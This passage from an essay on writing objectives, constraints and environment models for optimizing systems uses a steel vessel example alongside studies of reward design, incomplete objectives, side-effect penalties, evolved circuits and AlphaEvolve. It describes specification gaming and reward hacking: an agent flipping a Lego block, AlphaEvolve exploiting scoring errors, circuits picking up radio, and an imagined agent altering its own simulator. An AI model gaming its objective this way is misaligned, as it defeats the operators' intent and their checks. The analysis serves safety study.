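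Douglas objects on more practical grounds that people who use a study never learn about many of the risky choices its authors made, such as how they classified the borderline slides, so they cannot weigh the risks themselves. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was faulty but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that they cannot avoid value judgments in practice.

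A vessel has only one thickness, so a system that must output a single design cannot do what Jeffrey recommends. In one of his own examples, someone betting on whether the ice on a lake will hold can match the size of the bet to their confidence, but someone deciding whether to walk on it must either step onto the ice or stay off. Whoever fixes the thickness has accepted that it is safe enough. The operator should make that judgment, because the system would have to know what people would mind losing to make it. Jeffrey allowed for this too, saying that a scientist could make a separate decision for each use. A safety factor of 3 for a vessel beside a school is such a decision, and it would be a mistake to reuse the design elsewhere without reconsidering the number.

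The operator could instead ask the system for the probability of failure at each thickness and then choose a thickness. Suppose the steel's strength is normally distributed with a mean of 250 MPa, and the pressure is exactly 2 MPa. The table gives the probability that the wall stretches permanently for standard deviations in strength of 25 MPa and 50 MPa. The latter would be a very wide spread for steel.

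| Safety factor | Thickness | Mass per metre | Chance of yielding, spread 25 MPa | Chance of yielding, spread 50 MPa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 mm | 99 kg | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 1.5 | 6 mm | 148 kg | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 21 |
| 2 | 8 mm | 197 kg | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 160 |
| 3 | 12 mm | 296 kg | 1 in 76 billion | 1 in 2,300 |

Such a table makes the operator's choice clearer, but its probabilities depend heavily on the assumed spread. At a factor of 2, doubling the spread makes failure more than 20,000 times as likely. An operator who has tested only a few samples must choose a spread for the environment model, and underestimating it could get someone killed. So even a system that only reports probabilities relies on an earlier value judgment, as Douglas would expect. Separating the two decisions still helps, because a colleague can then challenge the assumption about the steel without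 reopening the argument about how much safety to require.

### Three ways to write a trade-off

An operator who cares about both weight and safety can combine them into one score, put a limit on one and optimize the other, or ask for a range of designs and pick from them.

To combine kilograms and deaths in a weighted sum, the operator needs a common unit. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests money for self-driving cars, and notes that some outcomes already have a price. For example, governments use a "value of statistical life" to judge what a small reduction in the risk of death is worth. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million.

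Suppose that the vessel is one metre long, that finished steel costs $5 per kilogram, and that one person dies whenever a vessel's wall yields. With the smaller spread in strength and a failure cost of $11.6 million, the total cost is lowest at a safety factor of about 1.8. The best factor would be 1.7 if a failure cost $1 million and 2.0 if it cost $100 million. With the larger spread and a failure cost of $11.6 million, the best factor is about 4.6. In this example, the price of a life, which people would argue about most, affects the best factor much less than the assumed spread in the steel's strength.

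If the operator leaves the probabilities out of the sum, no weight on the safety factor makes the system settle on 12 mm. Suppose the system must minimize the mass in kilograms, minus 98 points for each unit of safety factor. Each unit adds 98.6 kg, so the system makes the wall as thin as it is allowed to. With 99 points per unit, adding steel always improves the score, so the wall grows without limit.

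Weighted sums can also miss good compromises. Suppose three designs score 1 and 10, 6 and 6, and 10 and 1 on cost and harm, where lower is better. Many people would choose the middle one. But the two extremes average 5.5 on both measures, so at least one of them has a lower weighted sum than the middle design, whatever the weights. Knox and colleagues give an example in which adding is the wrong operation. If success means reaching the destination without a collision, progress on one condition cannot make up for failing the other.

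**Constraints and one objective.** The operator can instead require a safety factor of at least 3 and ask for the lightest vessel, which gives 12 mm. The operator then has to set a limit but not an exchange rate between steel and lives. This also fits Dalrymple and colleagues' call for safety conditions that a system can fully satisfy.

The optimizer will put the design exactly on the limit, because any extra margin adds mass without improving the score. A limit also allows no trade-offs. A vessel with a factor of 2.99 fails even if its shape halves the weight, and there is no credit for exceeding 3, even if a little more steel would make the vessel much safer. Limits can also conflict. If the operator requires less than 250 kg per metre as well, no vessel of this steel and radius meets both limits, and someone has to decide which one to relax.

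A limit on the probability of failure can give worse results than a safety factor, even though it seems better founded. A limit of one in a million requires a safety factor of about 1.9 with the smaller spread in the steel's strength, but about 20 with the larger spread. The wall would then be 81 mm thick, too thick for the thin-wall formula to hold. A sensible engineer would reject that answer and buy better steel, but the system can do this only if the operator has listed the choice of steel among the things it may change.

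**A set of best trade-offs.** The system returns the Pareto set, meaning every design that nobody could improve in one respect without making it worse in another. For the vessel, this is the whole range of thicknesses sampled in the table above. The operator can see the benefit of each extra millimetre without having to state an exchange rate in advance.

The method suits tasks in which prices change. Knox and colleagues note that a car's designers could wait until after training to set the weight on fuel, then adjust it whenever the price of petrol changes. But a person still has to choose among the designs, and their number grows quickly. With ten steps for each quantity, two quantities give about ten designs to compare. The eight concerns that Knox and colleagues list for driving, from collisions to wear on the vehicle, could give ten million. The set also includes extreme designs, such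 as the vessel with an even chance of yielding.

A person's choice of design is also human feedback, so nobody should use those choices to train a system that is meant not to model people, even though the system then cannot learn to offer better lists. For the vessel, I expect a mixture to work best, with a minimum factor to exclude designs nobody should consider, mass as the objective, and a few solutions at different factors for a person to compare.

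### How well experts choose the numbers

Engineers who train systems by reinforcement learning routinely write objectives of this kind. They write a reward function, which gives the learner a score at each step, and the learner is trained to maximize the total. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reward functions to teach simulated or real cars to drive, and studied 10 of them closely, usually by writing to their authors. They applied eight checks, which they call sanity checks because each is simple enough to do by hand.

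| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the function reward guesses about how to drive well, as well as good outcomes? | 13 of 19 clearly did, and 2 more arguably did |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 preferred a crash halfway to staying parked |
| Does it accept a reasonable level of risk? | None of 9 demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old |
| Can the learner exploit a loophole? | No blatant cases, though one car hugged the centre of the track because that paid |
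| Does it omit something that matters? | No count; a typical omission would be passenger comfort |
| Does it count something twice? | No count; penalties for collisions and for repairs would overlap |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| Did the paper describe the whole problem? | 1 of 10 did |

The check on risk shows how a designer can build a value judgment into a function without noticing. Suppose a function awards 1 point per kilometre and deducts 10 for a collision, and the trip is 10 km long. Staying parked scores 0, a completed trip scores 10, and a crash halfway scores 5 − 10, or −5. A car that completes one trip in three and crashes halfway on the other two averages zero, the same score as a parked car, although it has a collision every 10 km on average. In such a function, the penalty equals the average number of kilometres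 between collisions at which driving scores the same as staying parked. A designer who picks a penalty of 100 because it looks heavy has therefore accepted one collision every 100 km as no worse than staying parked.

Even the most cautious of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined would have rated a car as acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk teenagers. One of the nine came from a racing game, which they say should not be judged by the standards of real roads. They also consider a defence of the others, that a learner facing a heavy crash penalty may find it safest never to move. They answer that designers can start with a competent driver, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the learner improves.

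These were research projects, and the cars were not about to go on the road. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), which involved some of the same researchers, reports a more controlled test. Thirty people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, had an hour to write a reward function for a tiny simulated world. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

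Of the experts, 53% submitted a function whose best strategy was wrong in at least one layout of the world. Most of these functions worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. The ranking seems reasonable, but the learner adds up points over the whole run. It could collect 0.3 at every step by standing at the water and drinking, whereas going to eat risked a long walk back at −1 a step, so the best strategy was to drink forever. Like this participant, 83% of the experts rated how good each state was, and few considered how the points would add up.

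Trial and error caused a different problem, because participants tuned their reward functions to suit whichever learning algorithm they were using at the time. Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout, 15 had discarded a function that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard learning algorithm. One of them had tried a function that scored about 138,000 with a particular algorithm, but submitted one that scored about 1,000. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

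Both studies describe how people worked some years ago, and a grid with four numbers is much simpler than a vessel or a car. The grid was easier than real work in one respect, because everyone knew exactly what the agent was supposed to achieve. Better learning algorithms would not fix these failures. A stronger learner would have found the drinking strategy more reliably, and it would still have weighed collisions by the penalty it was given.

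## What happens when the objective leaves something out

The participants in Booth and colleagues' experiment knew which four numbers they had to choose, but on a real task the operator must first notice that there is a number to choose. Leaving something out is a different mistake from setting a safety factor too low, because the operator has not thought about the matter at all. People who work from an incomplete list usually leave alone whatever it doesn't mention, but if the score does not depend on something, an optimizer will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in score.

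### Trading away what the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of an objective that leaves something out. A state of the world consists of L attributes, and a person wants more of each. The attributes share a limited resource such as money, space or attention, so only some combinations are possible. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The person cannot change the world directly, and instead gives a robot an objective that mentions only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot moves the world through possible states and eventually maximizes the objective.

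By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the objective leaves out will be at its floor. Suppose one of them were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute that the objective mentions. The new state would be possible and score higher, so the earlier state was not final. The argument works for any choice of attributes and any weights, as long as more of each mentioned attribute always raises the score.

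Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a service that recommends content to its users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and because users have limited attention, the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective.

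The table shows one possible run. No attribute can fall below 0, and the service starts at (3, 3, 6.40, 6.40). The robot raises revenue and engagement equally and lowers the other two attributes equally.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.81 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 8 | 19.66 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
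| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The first trades are good because each point gained on the objective lowers diversity and well-being, which the objective leaves out, by only about half a point. By the third row the trade is one for one, and by the fifth each extra point on the objective loses seven points of diversity and well-being. Gaining the last 0.14 points on the objective lowers them by 2 points.

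An operator who watches only the objective sees steady progress throughout, but the service is better than it was at the start only until the objective reaches 12.81, 84% of the way up. A short trial, or a weak optimizer that gets no further than the third row, would therefore show real improvement. That would not show that the objective is sound, because a stronger optimizer pursuing the same objective makes the service worse than it was at the start.

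Even the early gains depend on the service starting with too little of the two attributes in the objective. If it starts at (6.40, 6.40, 3, 3) instead, true value falls from the first step.

### How bad it can get

The damage in the example stops at 14.14 because diversity and well-being cannot go below 0. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the loss has no such limit. The first is that, for any level of true value u, however low, the possible states worth at least u form a compact set, here a bounded region that includes its own edge. In other words, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than u. Diminishing returns usually ensure this. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the objective has a low enough minimum.

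When both conditions hold, a robot that optimizes an incomplete objective as far as possible will bring true value down to u or below. This is true whichever attributes the objective mentions, even if it omits only one, and whatever optimization method the robot uses.

The proof uses the same swap as before. Because the set is compact, one of the states worth at least u has the highest score on the objective. Lowering an unmentioned attribute of that state a little and spending the freed resource on a mentioned one produces a state that scores higher still. A robot that keeps raising its score must therefore eventually pass the highest score of any state worth at least u, and every state beyond that score is worth less than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse, that if the first condition fails, it is possible to construct an incomplete objective for which the loss is not inevitable.

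These results assume that all the attributes draw on a shared resource, which is often false in narrow tasks. For example, painting a vessel green doesn't weaken it, so optimizing for strength creates no pressure to change the colour. The assumption becomes more plausible as a system gains more ways of turning one thing into another.

The theorems also require an objective that always rewards more. If the designers asked only for revenue and engagement of 5 each, the robot could stop there. But a state with no diversity meets that target as well as one with a diversity of 5, so the target removes the pressure to reduce diversity but doesn't prevent the robot from reducing it.

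Even a rough limit on the omitted attributes is enough to prevent the loss. If the designers add that neither diversity nor well-being may fall below 3, the robot ends at (6.40, 6.40, 3, 3), which is worth 18.81, exactly what the service was worth at the start. With a limit of 4, the final state is worth 19.66. But designers can only write a limit for an attribute they have remembered.

### Rust

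The steel vessel shows the same effect. Suppose the operator asks for the lightest wall with a safety factor of at least 1.5, and the system returns a 6 mm wall. At working pressure, a 4 mm wall would be about to stretch permanently, so the margin is 2 mm. If corrosion removes 0.1 mm a year and nobody has mentioned it, the margin is gone after 20 years. The last column uses the smaller of the two spreads in the steel's strength, 25 MPa.

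| Years in service | Wall | Safety factor | Chance that the wall has yielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 mm | 1.5 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 5 | 5.5 mm | 1.38 | 1 in 310 |
| 10 | 5 mm | 1.25 | 1 in 44 |
| 15 | 4.5 mm | 1.13 | 1 in 7.5 |
| 20 | 4 mm | 1 | 1 in 2 |

The system met its specification. A thicker wall lasts longer but uses more steel, and the objective included only the weight of the steel, so the system chose the thinnest wall that the constraint allowed. An engineer who took an 8 mm plate from stock would have had 40 years before the wall rusted down to 4 mm, even without having thought about rust. Spare material like this happens to make up for many omissions, and an optimizer that minimizes weight removes it.

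The same omission does more harm when the system has more freedom. Suppose the operator also lets the system choose the steel, and it finds one with twice the yield stress that rusts at the same rate. The wall is now 3 mm thick, and its 1 mm margin rusts away in 10 years.

An operator who thinks of rust can easily allow for it. Allowing for a loss of 0.1 mm a year over 30 years adds 3 mm to the wall and raises the mass from about 148 kg to 222 kg per metre. An operator who had never thought of rust but chose a safety factor of 3 would also be safe from it for decades, at twice the original mass. A large margin can make up for omissions the operator doesn't know about, but only those that thicker steel happens to fix.

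### Goods, conditions and prohibitions

The missing line can belong in the objective, the environment model or the constraints. People overlook each for different reasons, so it helps to treat them separately.

Sometimes a specification leaves out a quality that the solution ought to have. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down, which raised that face without any stacking. A fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. The first requirement is so obvious that nobody would think to tell it to a child. Krakovna and colleagues add that small mistakes in the specification matter more as algorithms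 improve, since a poor algorithm may never find the strange solution that a better one finds.

Rust is an unnamed operating condition, a circumstance the solution has to withstand. Engineers can miss such conditions even in systems they check with great care. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, killing two of the 70 people on board, a pilot and a passenger.

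The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes control logic that blocked some of the aircraft's braking devices until sensors indicated that it was on the ground. The ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to destroy lift, could deploy only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both gears were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers could deploy only if the shock absorbers were compressed. These conditions were there because deploying either device in flight can be disastrous.

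The crew had added 20 knots to their approach speed because of reports of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. They also banked the aircraft to counter a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, and the left wheels touched down 9 seconds and 755 m later. Until the left wheels touched down, neither sign was present, and the pilots could not override the lock. The wheel brakes, which had a separate condition, began to work about 4 seconds after the left wheels touched down. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

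The control logic did what its designers had written, but their definition of "on the ground" fitted ordinary landings and failed for a fast one on a single gear. However, the Main Commission gave the crew's decisions as the cause, since they had landed with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit when they could still have gone around for another attempt. It listed the design among the factors that affected the crew's actions and recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency override. No optimizer was involved, and the gap was exposed by a rare combination of weather and flying. An optimizer would move toward such a gap whenever that improved the score.

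Prohibitions are the hardest to list, because the operator may never have imagined the routes to the score that they need to block. Marklund and colleagues describe an imaginary coding agent that is put in charge of an energy grid and alters its own simulator. Its designers had not forbidden this because it had not occurred to them. Marklund and colleagues think that designers can typically patch an objective against any single failure once they have seen it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

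### Penalties on side effects

Some researchers have therefore looked for one instruction to replace the endless list, telling the system to do the task and otherwise change as little as possible. Yudkowsky's version of the challenge is to have an AI put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the level of their cells, and do nothing else. A laboratory could check with a microscope whether the strawberries match, but "nothing else" has to rule out everything from stealing the strawberries to dismantling the laboratory.

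Staying close to the present state of the world is a sensible default because that state already reflects much of what people want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give three reasons for this in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. People have improved the world to suit themselves, they still do, and evolution has adapted them to the conditions they live in, such as the amount of oxygen in the air. A system that stays close to the present state preserves the oxygen level even if its specification doesn't mention it.

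One definition of catastrophe also uses the present to measure harm, rather than comparing two robots. It measures how far the system has moved things from the world as it would be if nobody deployed it towards a world that bears no relation to what people want. In the recommendation service, the world without the system is worth 18.81. If a service that neglected all four attributes would be worth 0, the fall to 14.14 covers about a quarter of the distance.

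In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a perfect ban on side effects is provably safe. If the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, and the objective scores the others correctly, then any gain on the objective is an equal gain in true value. However, the ban can leave little room for improvement. In the example, keeping diversity and well-being at 6.40 takes 82 of the 100 units of attention. The best use of the remaining 18 is to keep revenue and engagement at 3 each, where they already are, so the robot can't improve on its starting point.

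A penalty is more flexible than a ban. If the score is revenue plus engagement, minus a fixed weight for every point by which diversity or well-being changes, the outcome depends on the weight.

| Penalty weight | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 |
| 0.1 | 7.04 | 0.70 | 15.48 |
| 0.5 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 18.97 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
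| 2 | 3.16 | 6.32 | 18.97 |
| 2.14 or more | 3 | 6.40 | 18.81 (no action) |

The best weight is 1 because a point of diversity is worth as much as a point of revenue. An operator who forgot about diversity can't know this, but a rough guess is enough here, since any weight between 0.47 and 2.13 is better than doing nothing. The table also assumes that the penalty applies only to the two forgotten attributes. A general penalty is designed without knowing what the operator forgot, so it may also penalize changes the operator asked for. If it penalizes changes to all four attributes equally, the robot stops acting at a weight of only 0.68.

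A single penalty weight works in this example because the two forgotten attributes matter equally. If losing a point of well-being were a hundred times worse than losing a point of diversity, the penalty would still treat both losses alike. Any weight large enough to stop the robot from lowering well-being would then also stop it from lowering diversity, and the robot would do nothing.

Shah worries that a system told to prefer low-impact actions would rarely act, and he has the same worry about every general penalty. He thinks no such penalty can at once be independent of human values, strict enough to rule out every catastrophe and loose enough for useful work, though he said he had not proved it.

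Research on impact penalties has mostly tried to measure impact without referring to what people value, which suits a system that does not model them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two such penalties. Relative reachability penalizes actions that leave the system less able to reach other states, which discourages changes it cannot undo. Attainable utility preservation gives the system additional goals and penalizes actions that greatly change how well it could pursue them. Smashing the only vase in the house would raise the first penalty, and seizing a warehouse full of tools would raise the second.

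Any measure of change also needs a baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) explains that the state in which the system started works badly as a baseline because using it penalizes changes the system did not cause. A system that manages a city's transit, for example, would have a reason to stop the city from growing. The alternative is to compare with what would have happened if the system had done nothing, either from the beginning or at the current step. Comparing step by step avoids penalizing the same action twice and guarantees that inaction is never penalized.

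That guarantee makes doing nothing attractive. *RLVP* (2026) describes training AI agents with a reward for the outcome and penalties for bad steps. When the training used a penalty with no outcome reward, task success fell to zero in every run, which the paper calls the inaction trap. This result is weaker than Shah's claim, because the penalties covered specific, checkable steps rather than every possible catastrophe, and the trap disappeared once the outcome reward was restored. It does show that a penalty cannot replace a well-written objective.

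Nobody has shown that general measures of impact work outside simple settings. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that they apply only to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds, because the system must observe the state of its surroundings, and an agent in an open-ended environment cannot observe everything.

Not all supporters of impact measures claim that the measures can be independent of human values. One contributor to *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion among safety researchers, thought it might be impossible to design a measure that is both useful and truly value-agnostic. They argued that this hardly matters, because designing the measure only has to be easier than teaching a machine human values in general. They gave the example of inferring preferences from the way people have arranged the world, a method Shah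 has worked on. This is a fair answer for most AI systems, but a system that infers people's preferences has a human model. For a system that does not model people, the operator would have to supply the values by deciding which changes count and how much.

The case for penalties is stronger when the system's job is small. *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* lists, as one use, limiting the influence of early AI systems that have a narrow function and don't need to change the world on a large scale. An operator who asks for a protein's structure loses little if the system does nothing except print an answer.

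Penalties on side effects also mainly address missing prohibitions. They can protect some missing goods, but they do little about missing operating conditions. The system does not cause the rust on the vessel, so the rust is not a side effect, and an environment model without rust will never predict a burst. If the penalty counts the ore, fuel and transport used to make the steel, it will favour the thinner wall.

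## Describing the physical world the solution must work in

Even if the vessel's environment model allows for rust, its stress equation can also be wrong. The thin-wall formula describes a plain tube, but a real vessel needs an opening for the gas. By standard mechanics, the stress at the edge of a small round hole in such a wall is about 2.5 times the stress elsewhere. A 6 mm wall with a safety factor of 1.5 carries 167 MPa, so the calculated stress beside the hole is about 417 MPa, which exceeds the yield stress of 250 MPa. The steel there would stretch permanently the first time anyone filled the vessel. Engineers put a thicker ring of steel around the opening, but a system that minimizes weight using this formula will never add one, because the formula ignores the hole and the ring adds mass.

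Here the objective and the constraint were right, but the model left out some physics. An environment model can fail in two other ways. A solution may depend on something that is present during testing but absent in use, or the scoring program may contain numerical errors that a search can exploit to raise its score.

### Circuits that depended on the laboratory

An operator can avoid simulators by testing every candidate on real hardware. Thompson (1997) did this in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, using a reconfigurable chip, a grid of simple cells whose functions and connections software can set. He used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock and no outside components, although its cells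 respond in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary.

An evolutionary algorithm kept 50 configurations at a time, chose the better ones as parents and made small random changes. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The measuring circuit responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so a useless circuit that copied its input to its output earned a few points, and the search got stuck on such circuits. Thompson adjusted the score until they earned nothing.

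After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible errors. Thompson then fixed cells at constant values, one after another, to see which mattered, and found that the circuit used only 32. Some of these had no wired path to the output. The output of one connected to nothing, yet the circuit failed badly when he fixed that cell. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

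The circuit worked across the temperature range of about 10 degrees that the laboratory had experienced during the experiment. When Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the windows, the output began to flicker. When he moved the same configuration to another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%. The search recovered perfect performance there within 100 generations, but the score dropped again when he moved the new circuits back to the original spot.

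Five years later, Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* described Layzell's search for an oscillator that would produce a steady 25 kHz signal from ten transistors and no capacitors. Searches that rewarded only oscillation made no progress, so he also rewarded any strong output, even noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well by amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs instead of oscillating steadily. The test sampled only two milliseconds of output, and the signals were stable enough over that time to pass for oscillation. Copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

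Some of the working circuits also depended on their surroundings. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope that measured them as a path to ground, and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%.

These circuits met the scoring criterion. The score depended on whatever happened in the laboratory during a test, including any effects of the PCs and the soldering iron. The algorithms contained no information about people or radio, so the results apply more directly to systems that do not model people than most evidence from language models does.

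Bird and Layzell argue that a simulated search could not have built the radio. Experimenters simulate only the influences they consider relevant, because simulating more would be too slow, so they decide in advance which interactions are possible. Bird and Layzell see this as a limitation because they wanted to understand how new senses evolve. An operator may welcome it, since a system that works in a simulator without radio waves cannot come to depend on them.

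A simulator may also be wrong about the parts it does include. Layzell's oscillators worked on the bench, but a simulation with all the stray capacitance he expected in the real circuit failed to oscillate. Researchers who evolve hardware call this kind of mismatch the reality gap. The reverse also happens, as with the vessel that looks safe in the model but stretches when somebody builds it.

### Scoring programs with numerical gaps

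Loopholes also appear in pure mathematics, where a specification has no physics to leave out. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites computer programs, the user's scoring program grades each version, and the next round starts from the better versions. AlphaEvolve is not a human-model-free system, because its language model learned from human text, but its scoring program is the kind of formal objective that the operator of a human-model-free system would have to write.

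In the first problem, AlphaEvolve had to find a function whose overlap with a shifted copy of itself stays as large as possible for every shift between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had already proved that the score, measured relative to the function's size, cannot exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring program estimated the integrals numerically. The search always ended with a highly irregular function that scored above the proven limit by exploiting errors in the estimate.

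As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose a program estimates the average of a function between 0 and 1 from its values at ten points, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the function equals 1 within 0.001 of each point and 0 everywhere else, the program estimates an average of 1, but the true average is 0.02. The team attributes the failure to inexperience and says it would now allow only step functions with fixed-width steps, which had worked well on similar problems.

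A problem about networks had a less obvious gap. The task was to find the smallest share of triples that can form triangles, given the share of possible pairs of points that are linked. The exact answer is known, and the team wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could find it. AlphaEvolve had to produce 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph of triangles against links. The scoring program joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, where smaller was better. AlphaEvolve got a smaller area than the one under the true curve.

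The mistake was to assume that every point on a straight line between two possible networks is also a possible network. A network with half its pairs linked can have no triangles, and one with two-thirds of its pairs linked can have as few as 22.2% of the possible triangles. Halfway between them, a straight line gives 11.1%, but the true minimum is 11.9%. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the true curve as possible.

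Georgiev and colleagues fixed the score with a rule they could prove. Removing links never adds triangles, and raising the share of linked pairs by one percentage point raises the minimum share of triangles by at most three points. At the halfway point, this rule gives credit for only 22.2%, which is much too cautious. But it never gives credit for a network that cannot exist, and the estimate improves as the search adds nearby networks. With this score, the search converged on the correct curve.

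In both cases the team could recognize the error because it already knew the best possible score, or a limit on it. An operator who asks for a new alloy rarely has such a limit, so an impossible score may look like a discovery.

For other problems, the team built in safeguards.

| Task | Weak point | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A convex polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance | Corners placed almost on top of each other look equidistant | Divide the error by the square of the shortest side |
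| Seven or eight equal cylinders of infinite length that all touch each other | Nearly parallel cylinders invite numerical errors | Require every contact to lie within a cube 100 units wide |
| As many points as possible lying on given numbers of lines | Rounded numbers cannot settle whether a point is exactly on a line | Use whole-number points and lines with rational slopes and intercepts |
| A function that changes sign for the last time as early as possible | Rounding errors hide a late change of sign | Check with a slower program that uses exact fractions |

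Such safeguards can also exclude good solutions. Some arrangements of points and lines cannot be drawn on a whole-number grid, so the search in the third row can never find them. The safeguards took little time to add, since preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours, but they required people who knew where numerical methods break down. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), another study that uses AlphaEvolve, likewise leaves it to the mathematician to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics.

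A scoring program can be correct even when it gives an unexpected score. In a problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to confirm a region they believed they had fully described, and the search kept indicating that the region was slightly larger. When they inspected the polynomials, they found that they had overlooked a consequence of one of their own conditions. This led them to conjecture two inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

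### Assumptions behind verified software

Formal verification goes further than a score by giving a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers. But the proof relies on a model of the program's surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three formally verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which runs across several computers that exchange messages. Code review and testing found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers, returned wrong results or invalidated the guarantees that the proofs were meant to give.

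The number alone gives a poor picture of how well verification worked. When the paper's abstract circulated on a system safety mailing list, Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, pointed out that it might mislead and quoted the paper's account of where the bugs were. They were in the specifications, the tools, and the "shim", a thin layer of unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system and the network. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking and found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. The proofs seem to have worked within their assumptions, and the failures occurred where something outside the proofs did not behave as assumed.

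Verdi's proof assumed that the proof checker, the compiler and the shim were correct, and that the network could produce only the faults described in its model. If that description leaves out a kind of fault, the proof does not cover how the program will behave when it occurs. The MIT lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* add that a specification may guarantee too little or too much, for example about whether a request takes effect at most once. A payment service whose specification omits that guarantee could be proved correct and still pay twice when the network delivers a message twice.

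The written assumptions of the proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, originally included that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. The hardware assumption can fail. In some memory chips, a program that reads one row of cells many thousands of times in quick succession can flip bits in a neighbouring row that it has no permission to change. Electrical interference between neighbouring cells causes this, and Thompson suspected the same cause in his circuit. A proof about the kernel's code cannot rule it out, but an operator who reads the list of assumptions can at least choose memory that resists it.

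### Working within the limits of a model

An operator can write a model's range of validity into the specification as constraints. For the vessel, these would require that the wall be thin compared with the radius and that the temperature stay within the range where the steel has been measured, and they would rule out using the formula near openings. The system then cannot earn points where the equation is unreliable. But the operator has to know the range, which can be hard to identify. In a problem about sets of numbers, AlphaEvolve produced examples that seemed to beat the best known rate of growth, but Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from the sets being relatively small and would not last as they grew.

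A safety margin can cover errors inside that range, but its size should depend on how widely the system searches. Suppose many designs have a true strength of 100, and a model predicts each one's strength with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. The system picks the design with the highest prediction.

| Designs scored | Average predicted strength of the chosen design | True strength |
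|---|---|---|
| 10 | 108 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 116 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 124 | 100 |

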